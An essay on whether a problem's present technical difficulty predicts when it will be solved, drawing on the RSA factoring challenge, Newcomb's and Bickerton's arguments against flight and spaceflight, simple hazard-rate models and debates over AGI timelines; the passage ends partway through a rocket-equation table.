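# Does present technical difficulty predict when a hard problem will be solved?

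## What a forecast from present difficulty claims

A forecast from present difficulty is a prediction of when a problem will be solved, based on how hard it is with the knowledge and tools of the time. People often make such forecasts about engineering problems, diseases and open questions in mathematics. In 1977 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest estimated that finding the two prime factors of a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method known. He and his co-inventors of the RSA cipher were confident that nobody would ever read a message they had encrypted using a 129-digit number, but a group of volunteers decrypted it in April 1994.

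Atkins, Graff and colleagues re-examined Rivest's figure in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (the title is the recovered message). Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder on division by a third in a billionth of a second, a speed that was still hard to imagine in 1994. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* calls his figure an estimate for the technology of the day, which is a little unfair, because he assumed much faster hardware and held only the method fixed. At that speed, the machine could do about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications in 40 quadrillion years. Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest had Pollard's rho method in mind, which needs about 2√p rounds of two multiplications each to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit factor, that comes to at most 1.3 × 10³² multiplications, a tenth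 as many, so he may have miscounted the zeros. If so, the figure should have been four quadrillion years, which is still a sound estimate for that one method. A method that mathematicians found later would have had a fair chance of finishing in two months on the same imaginary machine.

The arithmetic was roughly right and the "never" was wrong, which is possible because the inference has a premise that people tend to leave unspoken:

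1. With present knowledge and tools nobody can do X, or doing X would take N years.
2. Until date T, the people attempting X will have nothing much better than present knowledge and tools.
3. So nobody will do X before T.

Rivest's calculation supports line 1. Line 2 is a claim about future research and doesn't follow from any calculation about factoring. Reasoning as if line 2 were true means assuming that present conditions will stay fixed. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern counts this among the most common errors in the field, in which critics assume that a technology will be the same in 20 years as it is now.

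Many statements stop at line 1 and leave the rest to the reader. Scientific American, in an article on language models and the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, described AI as still nowhere near able to solve major open problems in mathematics. That may have been accurate at the time, but it doesn't imply any minimum wait. Other statements give a date. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, sees "essentially no chance" of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) within seven years, and cites among other things that about three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will get there. The experts' doubt concerns one method. The forecast also depends on no other method mattering by 2032, which might be true but needs its own argument.

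A weaker version of the inference, probably the more common one, doesn't need line 2. The claim is only that problems which look harder now will tend to be solved later. Tools can improve by any amount under this version, provided the improvement doesn't change which problems are harder than others.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

Much of the confusion about dates comes from line 1, because "we can't do X" can mean that X breaks a law of nature, that X is impossible by known means, or only that nobody knows how to do X. These meanings have very different implications for when X might be done.

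A perpetual motion machine would have to produce energy from nothing, which breaks a law of nature, so the forecast is "never", however good the tools become. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter by optimistic advocates of nanotechnology, calls it a good bet that no one will build a faster-than-light spacecraft, an antigravity machine or a cable twice as strong as diamond. Gwern rejects most arguments for impossibility but accepts those based on thermodynamics or information theory, because such limits rule out every approach. A mathematical proof of impossibility also rules out every approach.

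A forecast based on a physical law can still be wrong if the law doesn't apply to the goal. The physicist Michio Kaku, in Prospect's *The impossible made possible* (2008), recalls telling his optics students that Snell's law, which governs how light bends on entering a material, ruled out invisibility. But in 2006, physicists at Duke University and Imperial College hid an object from microwaves inside rings of copper studded with tiny circuits. The law as he had taught it assumes a uniform material, and the rings were not uniform.

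Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a mechanical computer he designed in the nineteenth century, was impossible by known means, meaning that no law of nature forbade it but the materials, methods and knowledge of the time could not produce it. *Hazards of Prophecy* (Clarke, 1962) attributes this to the fact that nobody could yet cut gears precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death in 1871, his biographer wrote that the engine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever. Computers based on Babbage's principles arrived in the 1940s, through electronics. A problem that is impossible by known means has to wait for new means, so the date of its solution depends on when they arrive. If the missing tool takes longer than a year to build, present difficulty can support a forecast that the problem won't be solved next year, but not that it will never be solved. The state of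 gear-cutting in 1880 gave no information about when electronics would arrive.

The weakest of these claims is that nobody knows a route. Mathematicians had been stuck since 1939 on the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when one can undo a set of polynomial equations. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI model resolved it on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. Before then, nobody could have said whether the answer was an afternoon or a century away. With Babbage's engine, people could at least name the missing part. When nobody has a candidate route, nobody can measure how much work remains, and existing methods may already be enough to solve the problem.

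Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, similarly distinguishes between a proof of impossibility from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that," and writes that he had only ever used "impossible" in the second sense. Someone confused about a field sees no path to a solution, but doesn't know how much work will remain once the confusion clears, and can apparently guess too high or too low. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky told a would-be funder that his AI project would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years, and he later decided that he had overestimated the difficulty of nearly every important problem in the field. But he also reports that the total work ahead of him grew, because he took on problems he had previously written off as impossible.

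Kaku's essay sorts "impossibilities" into those that violate known physics and those that don't, which is reasonable. He then gives the milder group of permitted ones a few decades to a century, and the harder group centuries to millennia, but he supports these ranges only with some remarks on the pace of current research. Whether physics permits something doesn't determine when people will achieve it. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler made this distinction more carefully in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, where he says that studies of what physics permits explore "timeless implications of known physical law" and not the time-bound results of what people do.

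### What people go on

A specialist's sense of difficulty is the most common evidence for line 1 and the hardest to inspect. In 1976 the number theorist Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of around 10⁸⁰, without special form, before the century ended. By 1994 Atkins and colleagues could cite factorizations of 116-digit and 120-digit numbers as steps toward their own. Guy's hunch presumably drew on long experience, but nobody can tell how much of it was about the numbers and how much was about the methods of 1976.

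The parts of a calculation can be examined separately, as Rivest's were, and a calculated forecast can be very accurate when the method stays the same. Factoring a 116-digit number had taken about 400 mips years (a mips year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second). From this, researchers predicted 950 for a 120-digit number, and the actual figure was 825. Extending the curve to 129 digits gives about 4,200, and the actual figure was 4,000 to 6,000. All of these factorizations used one algorithm over a short span. Atkins and colleagues estimated that the next size in common use would take 500,000 mips years or more, but warned that this estimate applied only to their own ageing algorithm and that a firm prediction was probably unwise.

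How much failed attempts reveal about a problem's difficulty depends on the skill of the people who made them. In May 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle (using ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle). Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, counts more than three hundred such papers since 1686. The one that prompted the vote came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans who held that the square root of a quantity is one eighth of it. Three hundred failures of that quality are weak evidence of what a strong mathematician could do. The Academy also had partial impossibility arguments from James Gregory and Newton, which were probably better evidence. Ferdinand Lindemann proved the Academy right in 1882 by showing that π is transcendental (not a root of any polynomial with whole-number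 coefficients), which makes the construction impossible.

People also cite the number of years a problem has stood open, and making sense of that takes a little vocabulary.

### Hazard rates, base rates and calibration

The hazard rate of a problem is the chance per year that someone solves it, given that it is still open. Engineers use the same quantity for machine parts, and Electropedia, an international dictionary of technical terms, defines it as the rate of failure at a given moment among items that have survived until then. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, or a hazard rate of roughly 0.7% a year. At that rate, about seven of 1,000 such open conjectures would be solved in the coming year. If the rate is constant, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely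 to be solved next year as one that has been open for ten years.

A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of comparable cases. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, uses an invented year in which it rained on 105 of 365 days, so the base rate of rain is 29%. A forecaster should start near 29% before considering the day's conditions.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated problems a 5% chance of being solved within twenty years, about one of them will be solved in that time.

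A median forecast is the date that a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. For a group, it is the middle answer. If five people say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2200, the median is 2040, while the last answer raises the mean to 2073. A median alone does not show how likely an early solution is. At the AI Impacts hazard rate, the median wait for a conjecture is a century, but the chance of a solution within ten years is about 7%.

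For forecasts from present difficulty to be reliable, problems that people judge harder should be solved later, and the predicted dates should be right on average. A forecaster can meet either condition without the other. Someone who predicts that three problems will take 10, 50 and 200 years, when they take 5, 25 and 100, has the order right but every time twice too long, which is easy to correct once noticed. Someone who says "60 years" about everything may be right on average, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose which problem to work on. Forecasts also need what meteorologists call skill, which means being more accurate than a simple reference such as the base rate. Judging a conjecture's difficulty adds nothing if it predicts the date no better than assuming that every conjecture has a 0.7% chance of being solved each year.

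### Why famous mistakes can't settle it

The usual evidence against forecasts from present difficulty is a list of experts who said "impossible" shortly before someone did the thing. *Forecast verification* has a table that makes the trouble with such lists plain. These are its invented rain figures, with the matching outcome for a forecast about a hard problem:

| | It rained (someone solved it) | It stayed dry (nobody did) |
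|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | 82 hits (correct optimism) | 38 false alarms (failed optimism) |
| Forecast "no" | 23 misses (failed pessimism) | 222 correct negatives (correct pessimism) |

A list of famous wrong predictions includes only the 23 misses, so readers can't tell from it whether the forecaster said "no" 25 times or 2,500 times. Here the forecaster said "no" 245 times and was right 91% of the time. Even the well-calibrated forecaster with twenty problems will add one miss to the list. Clarke's First Law is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, "he is very probably wrong". That is a claim about the bottom row as a whole, but Clarke argues for it from a few striking cases, such as Auguste Comte's statement in 1835 that we could never know the chemistry of the stars.

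People forect correct pessimism because no event follows to make it memorable. The Paris Academy was right about squaring the circle more than a century before the proof, but few people outside the history of mathematics tell that story. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* records a more famous case, the New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903), which put a working flying machine "from one million to ten million years" away about nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew. The newspaper was responding to the failure of Samuel Langley's aircraft. According to a remark on the same page, that machine was a fiasco and barely flew even after Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later. The newspaper was right about Langley's machine, but people remember the editorial for being wrong about flight.

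Timing adds to the bias, because a forecast that something will take 200 years could be proved wrong tomorrow but can't be confirmed for 200 years. Failures are therefore overrepresented among long forecasts whose outcome is already known, however good the forecasters are.

Someone could build the opposite list just as easily. The Foresight Institute chapter notes that for every Edison there were people selling electric hairbrushes to cure baldness, and most failed promises of that kind are as forgotten as the Academy's vote. A long run of correct pessimistic forecasts is also weak evidence. At a hazard rate of 0.7% a year, "not next year" is right 99.3% of the time, even when the forecaster knows nothing about the problem. Testing the inference requires forecasts gathered without regard to how they turned out, with all four boxes of the table filled in and a base rate for comparison.

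## Why holding today's tools fixed distorts a forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an extra hour of study raises exam marks, but compares only students who know the same amount about the subject. She will find almost no effect, because studying raises marks by adding to what students know, and she has held that constant. Statisticians call this controlling for a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect.

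Twenty more years help people solve a hard problem partly by giving them more attempts, but largely by bringing new instruments, methods and theories. A forecaster who allows for the extra attempts but holds today's tools fixed leaves out the main way hard problems get solved. Holding tools fixed makes sense for a laboratory deciding whether to fund an attempt this year, but it distorts a forecast about a date decades away.

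### A model with one missing tool

A small model illustrates how large the error can be. Suppose a problem has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year with present tools, for an average wait of 500 years. A new tool would raise the rate to 20% a year, for an average wait of five years. Nobody has the tool yet, but the hazard rate for its invention is 10% a year.

If the tools stay fixed, the chance of a solution within 20 years is 1 − e^(−0.002 × 20), or about 4%. If the tool can arrive, there are two ways for the problem to be still open after T years. Either nobody has invented the tool and nobody has managed without it, or someone did invent it and everyone has failed with it since. Let a be the arrival rate of the tool, h the hazard rate with present tools and H the hazard rate with the new one. The chance that the problem is still open is then

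e^(−(a + h)T) + (a / (H − a − h)) × (e^(−(a + h)T) − e^(−HT))

With the numbers above and T = 20, the first term is 0.13 and the second is 0.11, so the chance of a solution is about 76%. If the tool's arrival rate is only 1% a year, the chance is about 17%.

| Chance of a solution within | Tools fixed | Tool arrives at 1% a year | Tool arrives at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
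| 5 years | 1% | 3% | 16% |
| 20 years | 4% | 17% | 76% |
| 50 years | 10% | 42% | 99% |

Present difficulty enters this model only through h, which hardly affects the last column. If the problem were ten times easier with present tools, the 20-year chance would rise from 76% to 82%. If it were impossible with present tools (h = 0), the chance would still be 75%. Cutting the new tool's arrival rate by a factor of ten, however, would lower the chance from 76% to 17%. So the chance depends mostly on how soon the tool arrives, and studying the problem's present difficulty, even for years, may not reveal that.

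Present difficulty matters more when new tools arrive slowly. If they arrive at a rate of 1% a year, making the problem ten times easier raises the chance of solving it within 20 years from 17% to 42%. Present difficulty is also a decent guide over a year or so, even when tools arrive quickly.

The weaker claim that problems which look harder now will tend to be solved later can fail in the same way. Suppose a second problem has a hazard rate of 1% a year with present tools, five times the first problem's current rate, and no new tool is on the way. Its chance of being solved within 20 years is only 18%, against 76% for the first problem, which is harder today. The ranking by present difficulty still holds if new tools help all the problems about equally, which is probably common within a narrow field and less common across fields.

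The model has other inputs that nobody would know in practice. If the new tool raises the hazard rate to only 2% instead of 20%, the 20-year chance is about 21%, even with fast arrival. If the rate does rise to 20%, but only after two tools have arrived one after the other, the chance is about 46%. A forecaster who hears that a promising tool is coming should still ask how much it will help and what else is missing.

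A needed tool may also never arrive, or people may not use it. Mike Darwin, in *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability*, warns fellow advocates of cryonics (preserving the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them) against assuming that technology always advances. He argues that the Romans could have built hot-air balloons, because they made canvas in large quantities, worked the Colosseum's awnings with ropes and pulleys, and had obvious military reasons to want a view from above. But nobody flew one until the Montgolfier brothers in the eighteenth century. If he is right about the materials, a forecast based on present difficulty would have predicted the balloon many centuries too early. The example is a little unfair to forecasters, because there is no sign that any Roman was trying to build a balloon, while most hard problems that people forecast have somebody working on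 them.

Darwin's other cases are harder to dismiss. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator from a ship that sank around 80 BCE, was comparable in workmanship to the best clocks of the sixteenth century. Mechanical clocks took many more centuries to appear, so a tool can apparently be lost after it is invented. In 1974 Medtronic released a plutonium-powered pacemaker. Darwin reports that the surviving devices were still working flawlessly thirty years later, but small nuclear power sources never spread to everyday electronics, in his view because people would not handle them responsibly. In cases like these, allowing for new tools would have made a forecast worse unless the forecaster also allowed for tools being lost or failing to spread.

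### Three reasons for calling AGI distant

Yudkowsky made a similar criticism of AI forecasts in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title refers to the way a fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish. He argued that no comparable signal would precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), so people who meant to start preparing for it "later" would go on saying "later". As part of this argument he asked why so many experts were confident that AGI was decades away. In popular articles by heads of AI laboratories and similar figures, he found three main reasons:

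1. The writer doesn't know how to build AGI with present technology.
2. Getting even the present results out of AI systems takes long and painful work, which the public doesn't appreciate.
3. The writer works with AI systems all the time and can see how stupid they still are.

All three describe the present, and a date follows from them only if one adds something about how the present will change.

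Yudkowsky answers the first reason by arguing that the timing of a breakthrough depends on peak knowledge, meaning what the best-informed people anywhere know. Most experts have average knowledge, so their failure to see a route is weak evidence about whether the leading group can see one. In terms of the model, the missing tool may already exist without most of the field having heard of it. He adds that the leading people can also be wrong, citing Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who both thought their own achievements were remote a few years beforehand. These examples are famous because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The distinction between peak and average knowledge doesn't depend on them, though. It matters most when the leading group works in secret and least in fields where people publish everything within weeks.

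Yudkowsky's evidence for the second reason comes from Twitter, where he asked people to fill in N in this sentence: one computer science graduate can now do in a week anything that the whole research community could do with neural networks N or more years ago. The most common answer was five, which matched his own impression. So if researchers can do something at all, they will probably be able to do it easily within a few years, and the labour a result takes today is a poor guide to the labour it will take later. He adds that frontier work will always feel difficult, because nobody pays experts to do what a student can do in a week. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a handful of replies from strangers whose credentials he didn't know. The question also measures how quickly possible things become easy, whereas a forecast of AGI depends on how soon researchers can do things they can't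 yet do at all. He addresses this only briefly, by saying that the things which took enormous effort in 2017 were impossible in 2012.

A stronger reply is that the rate of improvement could fall. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5% a year.

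Despite these large declines, chip density kept doubling about every two years because the industry kept hiring, so the declines don't imply that new tools were arriving more slowly. The measure also counts percentage growth, and a doubling today adds far more transistors to a chip than a doubling did in 1971. But Bloom and his co-authors do give a reason to doubt that a past rate will continue once effort stops growing. If the arrival rate in the model starts at 10% a year and halves every decade, the chance that the tool arrives within 20 years is 66%, compared with 86% at a constant rate, and there is about a one in four chance that it never arrives.

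Yudkowsky says least about the third reason. He mainly remarks that experts will stop finding AI systems stupid only when the systems are more or less AGI already, so anyone who waits for that impression to change will get no warning. That seems right, but the weaknesses of present systems could still help predict when AGI will arrive. A long list of missing abilities suggests that several tools are missing, and in the model a second missing tool lowers the chance from 76% to 46%. But missing tools are hard to count, because two abilities that look separate might both come from one new method. Yudkowsky argues that to know AGI is decades away, people would need to understand it well enough to say which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and he doubts that anyone will understand it that well until nearly all the pieces are in place.

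### The two-year question

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% within two years. A few months later, researchers made a large, unexpected advance on Winograd schemas, but accuracy was still below 80%, so the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote.

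He concludes that the confident estimates of decades didn't come from any model of future progress. If people can say what will still be impossible after ten more years of research, they should already have much weaker predictions about the next two.

This is suggestive, but the panel's silence has a more charitable reading. The panellists could have named AGI itself as something that nobody would build in two years. Yudkowsky asked for the *least* impressive such thing, which requires knowing the limit of what is possible in that time, and someone can be unsure of that limit while being sure that AGI is beyond it. The question is more damaging to people who have no idea how far away AGI is, and Yudkowsky claims that the panellists were in that position. His evidence is his own account of one panel.

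### The same feeling at fifty years and at two

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that an expert's forecast of "fifty years" comes from a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. People often read the essay as an argument that AGI was near, but he says explicitly that "fifty years" is not a sign of an imminent breakthrough, since people had been saying it sixty years earlier too. He suspects that the best forecasters would have said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" in both situations, and he thinks that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. His argument supports a wide range of dates, including late ones, and counts equally against someone who is sure that the breakthrough will come within five years.

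The model behaves in the same way. If the tool has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the average wait for a solution is about 15 years at the start. If the tool hasn't arrived after a decade, the average remaining wait is still about 15 years, and it stays there until someone invents the tool. Within the model, a forecaster who repeats "about fifteen years" every year until then is making the best forecast available, even though she looks foolish afterwards. Similarly, for someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one, the expected number of further rolls is twenty before every roll, including the last.

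This holds exactly only when the forecaster knows the arrival rate. If she is unsure of it, a lack of progress is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose she starts out thinking that rates of 10% and 1% a year are equally likely. Her probability of a solution within 20 years is then the average of 76% and 17%, a little under one half. If five years pass without a solution, she should lower her probability for the faster rate only from 50% to 46%. After twenty years, she should lower it to 23%.

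She learns more if she can also see whether the tool has arrived. If neither the tool nor a solution has appeared, the figures are 39% after five years and 14% after twenty. Decades without any relevant new method are therefore a better argument for skepticism than decades without a solution alone. This holds only if people would recognise the tool when it arrived. The record would look the same if the advance had been made for some other purpose, or inside a project that publishes nothing.

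### Predicting knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic rules out some forecasts about new knowledge. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that a theoretical history modelled on theoretical physics is impossible.

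Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step. His reason for that step is that people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow, because then they would know it today. He found this convincing but admitted that it wasn't a proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he also held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, and that a society therefore can't predict its own future knowledge.

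McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would cause mass starvation. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. His pessimism was about the world rather than a research problem, but his forecast went wrong because he held present conditions fixed.

Alasdair MacIntyre (2021), in *Tras la Virtud* (a Spanish edition of his 1981 book *After Virtue*), gives an example that he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept,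 because making the prediction would require working out the concept.

He limits this to *radically* new concepts to answer the obvious objection that Jules Verne predicted flying machines. He replies that anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine was new but not radically new. He adds that Verne was guessing, and that the argument concerns predictions with rational grounds.

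These limits matter for forecasts about hard problems because people usually describe a problem by its goal. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without the concept of a wheel, that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years. He might have had decent grounds for this if his neighbours had been improving their sledges. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions a similar real case, in which people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

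The article's own, more direct objection to Popper is that he defines future knowledge as whatever people will know later and don't know now, which makes it trivially true that nobody has any of it now. He hasn't shown by logic that such knowledge will exist, or how much of it there will be. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The author still expects plenty of surprises in the future, but because of past evidence, not logic.

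MacIntyre's second argument, about mathematics, doesn't rely on Popper's. He imagines a computer program that predicts which unproved formulas in some field mathematicians will prove within ten years. He says the program would need a procedure for identifying provable formulas, but the logician Alonzo Church gave strong reasons to believe that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. He concludes that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic.

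The conclusion is too strong. Church's result rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every formula when proofs can be of any length. A proof that somebody writes within ten years has a limited length, and a program could in principle check every possible proof up to that length, though the search would be hopelessly slow. A forecast can also be useful without being infallible or identifying which formulas will be proved. The AI Impacts hazard rate for open conjectures, for instance, contains no information about any proof.

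Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments make it hard to defend a forecast that depends on knowing all the routes to a solution, because some routes may use concepts that nobody has yet. "No method will work before 2050" covers methods not yet invented, so it needs support from something like a law of nature. A confident early date has the same problem if it depends on a discovery that nobody has made. The arguments don't rule out every forecast of when a problem will be solved. Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as what will happen to an economy under stated circumstances. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest quotes his statement that the argument refutes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events.

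A forecaster can still estimate an arrival rate from the past, for instance by counting how often a field has produced a method that made old problems tractable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to observe, but held that a trend needs explaining and cannot by itself support an unconditional prediction. If a field has produced one major new method per decade while its workforce doubled each decade, the forecaster needs to know whether the workforce will keep doubling before she puts the chance of another such method at 10% a year.

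## Calculations that ruled out flight, spaceflight and nuclear power

Several scientists who ruled out flight, spaceflight or nuclear power published their reasoning, so readers can look for the step where each one went wrong. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) sorts such mistakes into two classes. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. In a *failure of imagination*, he reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Other people can catch a failure of nerve at the time by checking the argument, but they can't catch a failure of imagination this way because they don't have the missing fact either.

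### Newcomb's scaling argument

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), told readers of McClure's Magazine that a machine able to carry even one man would need some new metal or some new force. He returned to the subject in The Independent on 22 October 1903, a date that Today in Science History records, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. A chapter of Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) combines the two articles. His main argument is about size:

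1. The support that air gives a wing grows with the wing's area.
2. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its wing area grows four times and its weight eight times.
3. So each doubling halves the support per pound, and the smallest flying machine will be the first to succeed.

He expected that first success to come from a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

Line 1 is complete only if speed is fixed, because lift also grows with the square of the speed. Newcomb knew that speed helps, since he wrote that one can calculate a speed at which a plane will bear any required weight. A machine with every dimension doubled can fly if it goes about 41% faster, which takes about 41% more engine power per pound of machine. Size is therefore a handicap, but it grows too slowly to settle whether a man is too heavy. That depends on what engines and wings weigh, and Newcomb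 never put those weights into the calculation. He asked whether a machine of any size could support a human being, and wrote only that we "may well hesitate" before saying yes.

Line 2 holds only for an exact enlargement. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could in effect join many small machines together. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true", but asked how anyone would combine their forces. He was also waiting for a metal that, in a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. That is a density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre, so aluminium, at 2.7, was nearly light enough. No metal is that stiff at that thickness, but glider builders got stiffness from the structure instead, using cloth on a light wooden frame, with struts and wires bracing one wing against another as in a bridge.

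His worry about landing also came from one design. He imagined a flat plane ten feet square carrying a man at up to a few hundred feet per second, and asked how the pilot could slow down without falling. The Wrights' 1903 machine had curved wings with about five times that area and flew at roughly 45 feet per second.

A careful reader could have caught much of this at the time. In 1896 Samuel Langley had flown steam-driven models of about 12 kilograms for more than half a mile. He announced "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight" in an article for McClure's, quoted in Library of America's *From Into the Blue* (2013). The same magazine later printed Newcomb's remark about the insect.

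Newcomb also held that any breakdown in the air would be "necessarily fatal". In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute describes testing gliders, which had no engines to fail. He first dropped models from a housetop with bricks in place of passengers, then moved on to full-sized gliders after the German Otto Lilienthal had shown that they were feasible. Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, so Newcomb was right that flying would be dangerous. In 1903 Newcomb considered only steam and electricity for power, although Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize with a petrol-driven airship in 1901, as Chanute noted in a 1904 survey that Today in Science History reproduces.

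### What the Wrights changed

In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The number is doubtful, because it rests on his recollection and a later biography that Orville authorized has him saying a thousand years. But he was discouraged in 1901, because the brothers' glider that year had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables.

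That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in it. They found that the standard figure for air pressure, which engineers had used since the eighteenth century, was about 50% too high, and they designed their next glider from their own measurements. They also let the pilot balance the machine by twisting its wings to roll it, and steer it with a rudder and a front elevator. The pilot guided the machine as a bird's brain and nervous system guide the bird. Newcomb had noticed that birds have this guidance, but he counted the man as "dead weight" that the machine would have to carry.

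The engine was probably the least important part of the Wright brothers' achievement. It produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. Langley's engine produced more than 50 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds, yet his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice. Existing technology could already produce enough power for its weight, which Newcomb had thought would require a new discovery.

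He was still right in one sense, because flight in 1901 was arguably impossible by known means. The tables used to design wings were wrong, and nobody had a working system of control. But the Wright brothers, who were bicycle makers, solved both problems in about two years without discovering any new metal or force.

Newcomb's most famous sentence is genuine, although copies of it vary. In his book he says that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces can make a practicable machine for flying "long distances". He calls his demonstration of this as complete as "the demonstration of any physical fact" can be. Clarke changes a few words, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* had already reworded the sentence by 1911. Few people who repeat it notice the words "long distances". The longest flight of December 1903 covered 852 feet, so Newcomb was not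 strictly refuted until a flight of 24 miles in October 1905. His book reprinted the sentence a year later.

Another story about Newcomb is doubtful. Clarke writes that after hearing of the Wrights, Newcomb declared that no flying machine could carry a passenger as well as a pilot, but Clarke gives no source. The story may be a garbled version of what Newcomb wrote in 1901, before the Wrights' first powered flight, that a flying machine could not be expected to do more than "carry its owner".

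### Bickerton's energy sum

A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, argued in 1926 that nothing could be shot to the Moon. Clarke found Bickerton's paper in a library in Colombo and quotes the key passage. The quotation is probably accurate, because *Random Notes*, a 1935 New Zealand newspaper column by Kickshaws, repeats the same calculation and almost the same closing words.

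A projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles (11.3 kilometres) per second to escape the Earth. At that speed, one gram has a kinetic energy of about 63,500 joules, or the 15,180 calories Bickerton gave. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, yields less than 1,500 calories per gram. He reasoned that the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even with nothing to carry.

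The arithmetic is right. Clarke's first objection is that nitroglycerine is a poor choice, because kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight. That mixture still gives only about 2,300 calories per gram, and even hydrogen with oxygen gives only about 3,200, so no chemical rocket could leave the Earth if the fuel itself had to escape. Clarke's second objection is the one that matters. The fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket throws its burnt fuel backwards and leaves it behind.

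How much fuel that takes follows from the conservation of momentum. When a rocket expels a small fraction of its mass at exhaust speed u, the rest gains a speed of u times that fraction. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives the rocket equation:

v = u ln(m₀/m₁), or m₀/m₁ = e^(v/u)

For an escape speed of 11.2 kilometres per second, the equation gives these figures:

| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Starting mass per kilogram that escapes |
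|---|---|---|
| Powder rockets that Goddard tested in 1915–16 | 2.4 | 106 kg |
| Kerosene and oxygen, modern engine | 3.4 | 27 kg |
| Nitroglycerine, if all its energy became motion | 3.5 | 24 kg |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, modern engine | 4.4 | 13 kg |

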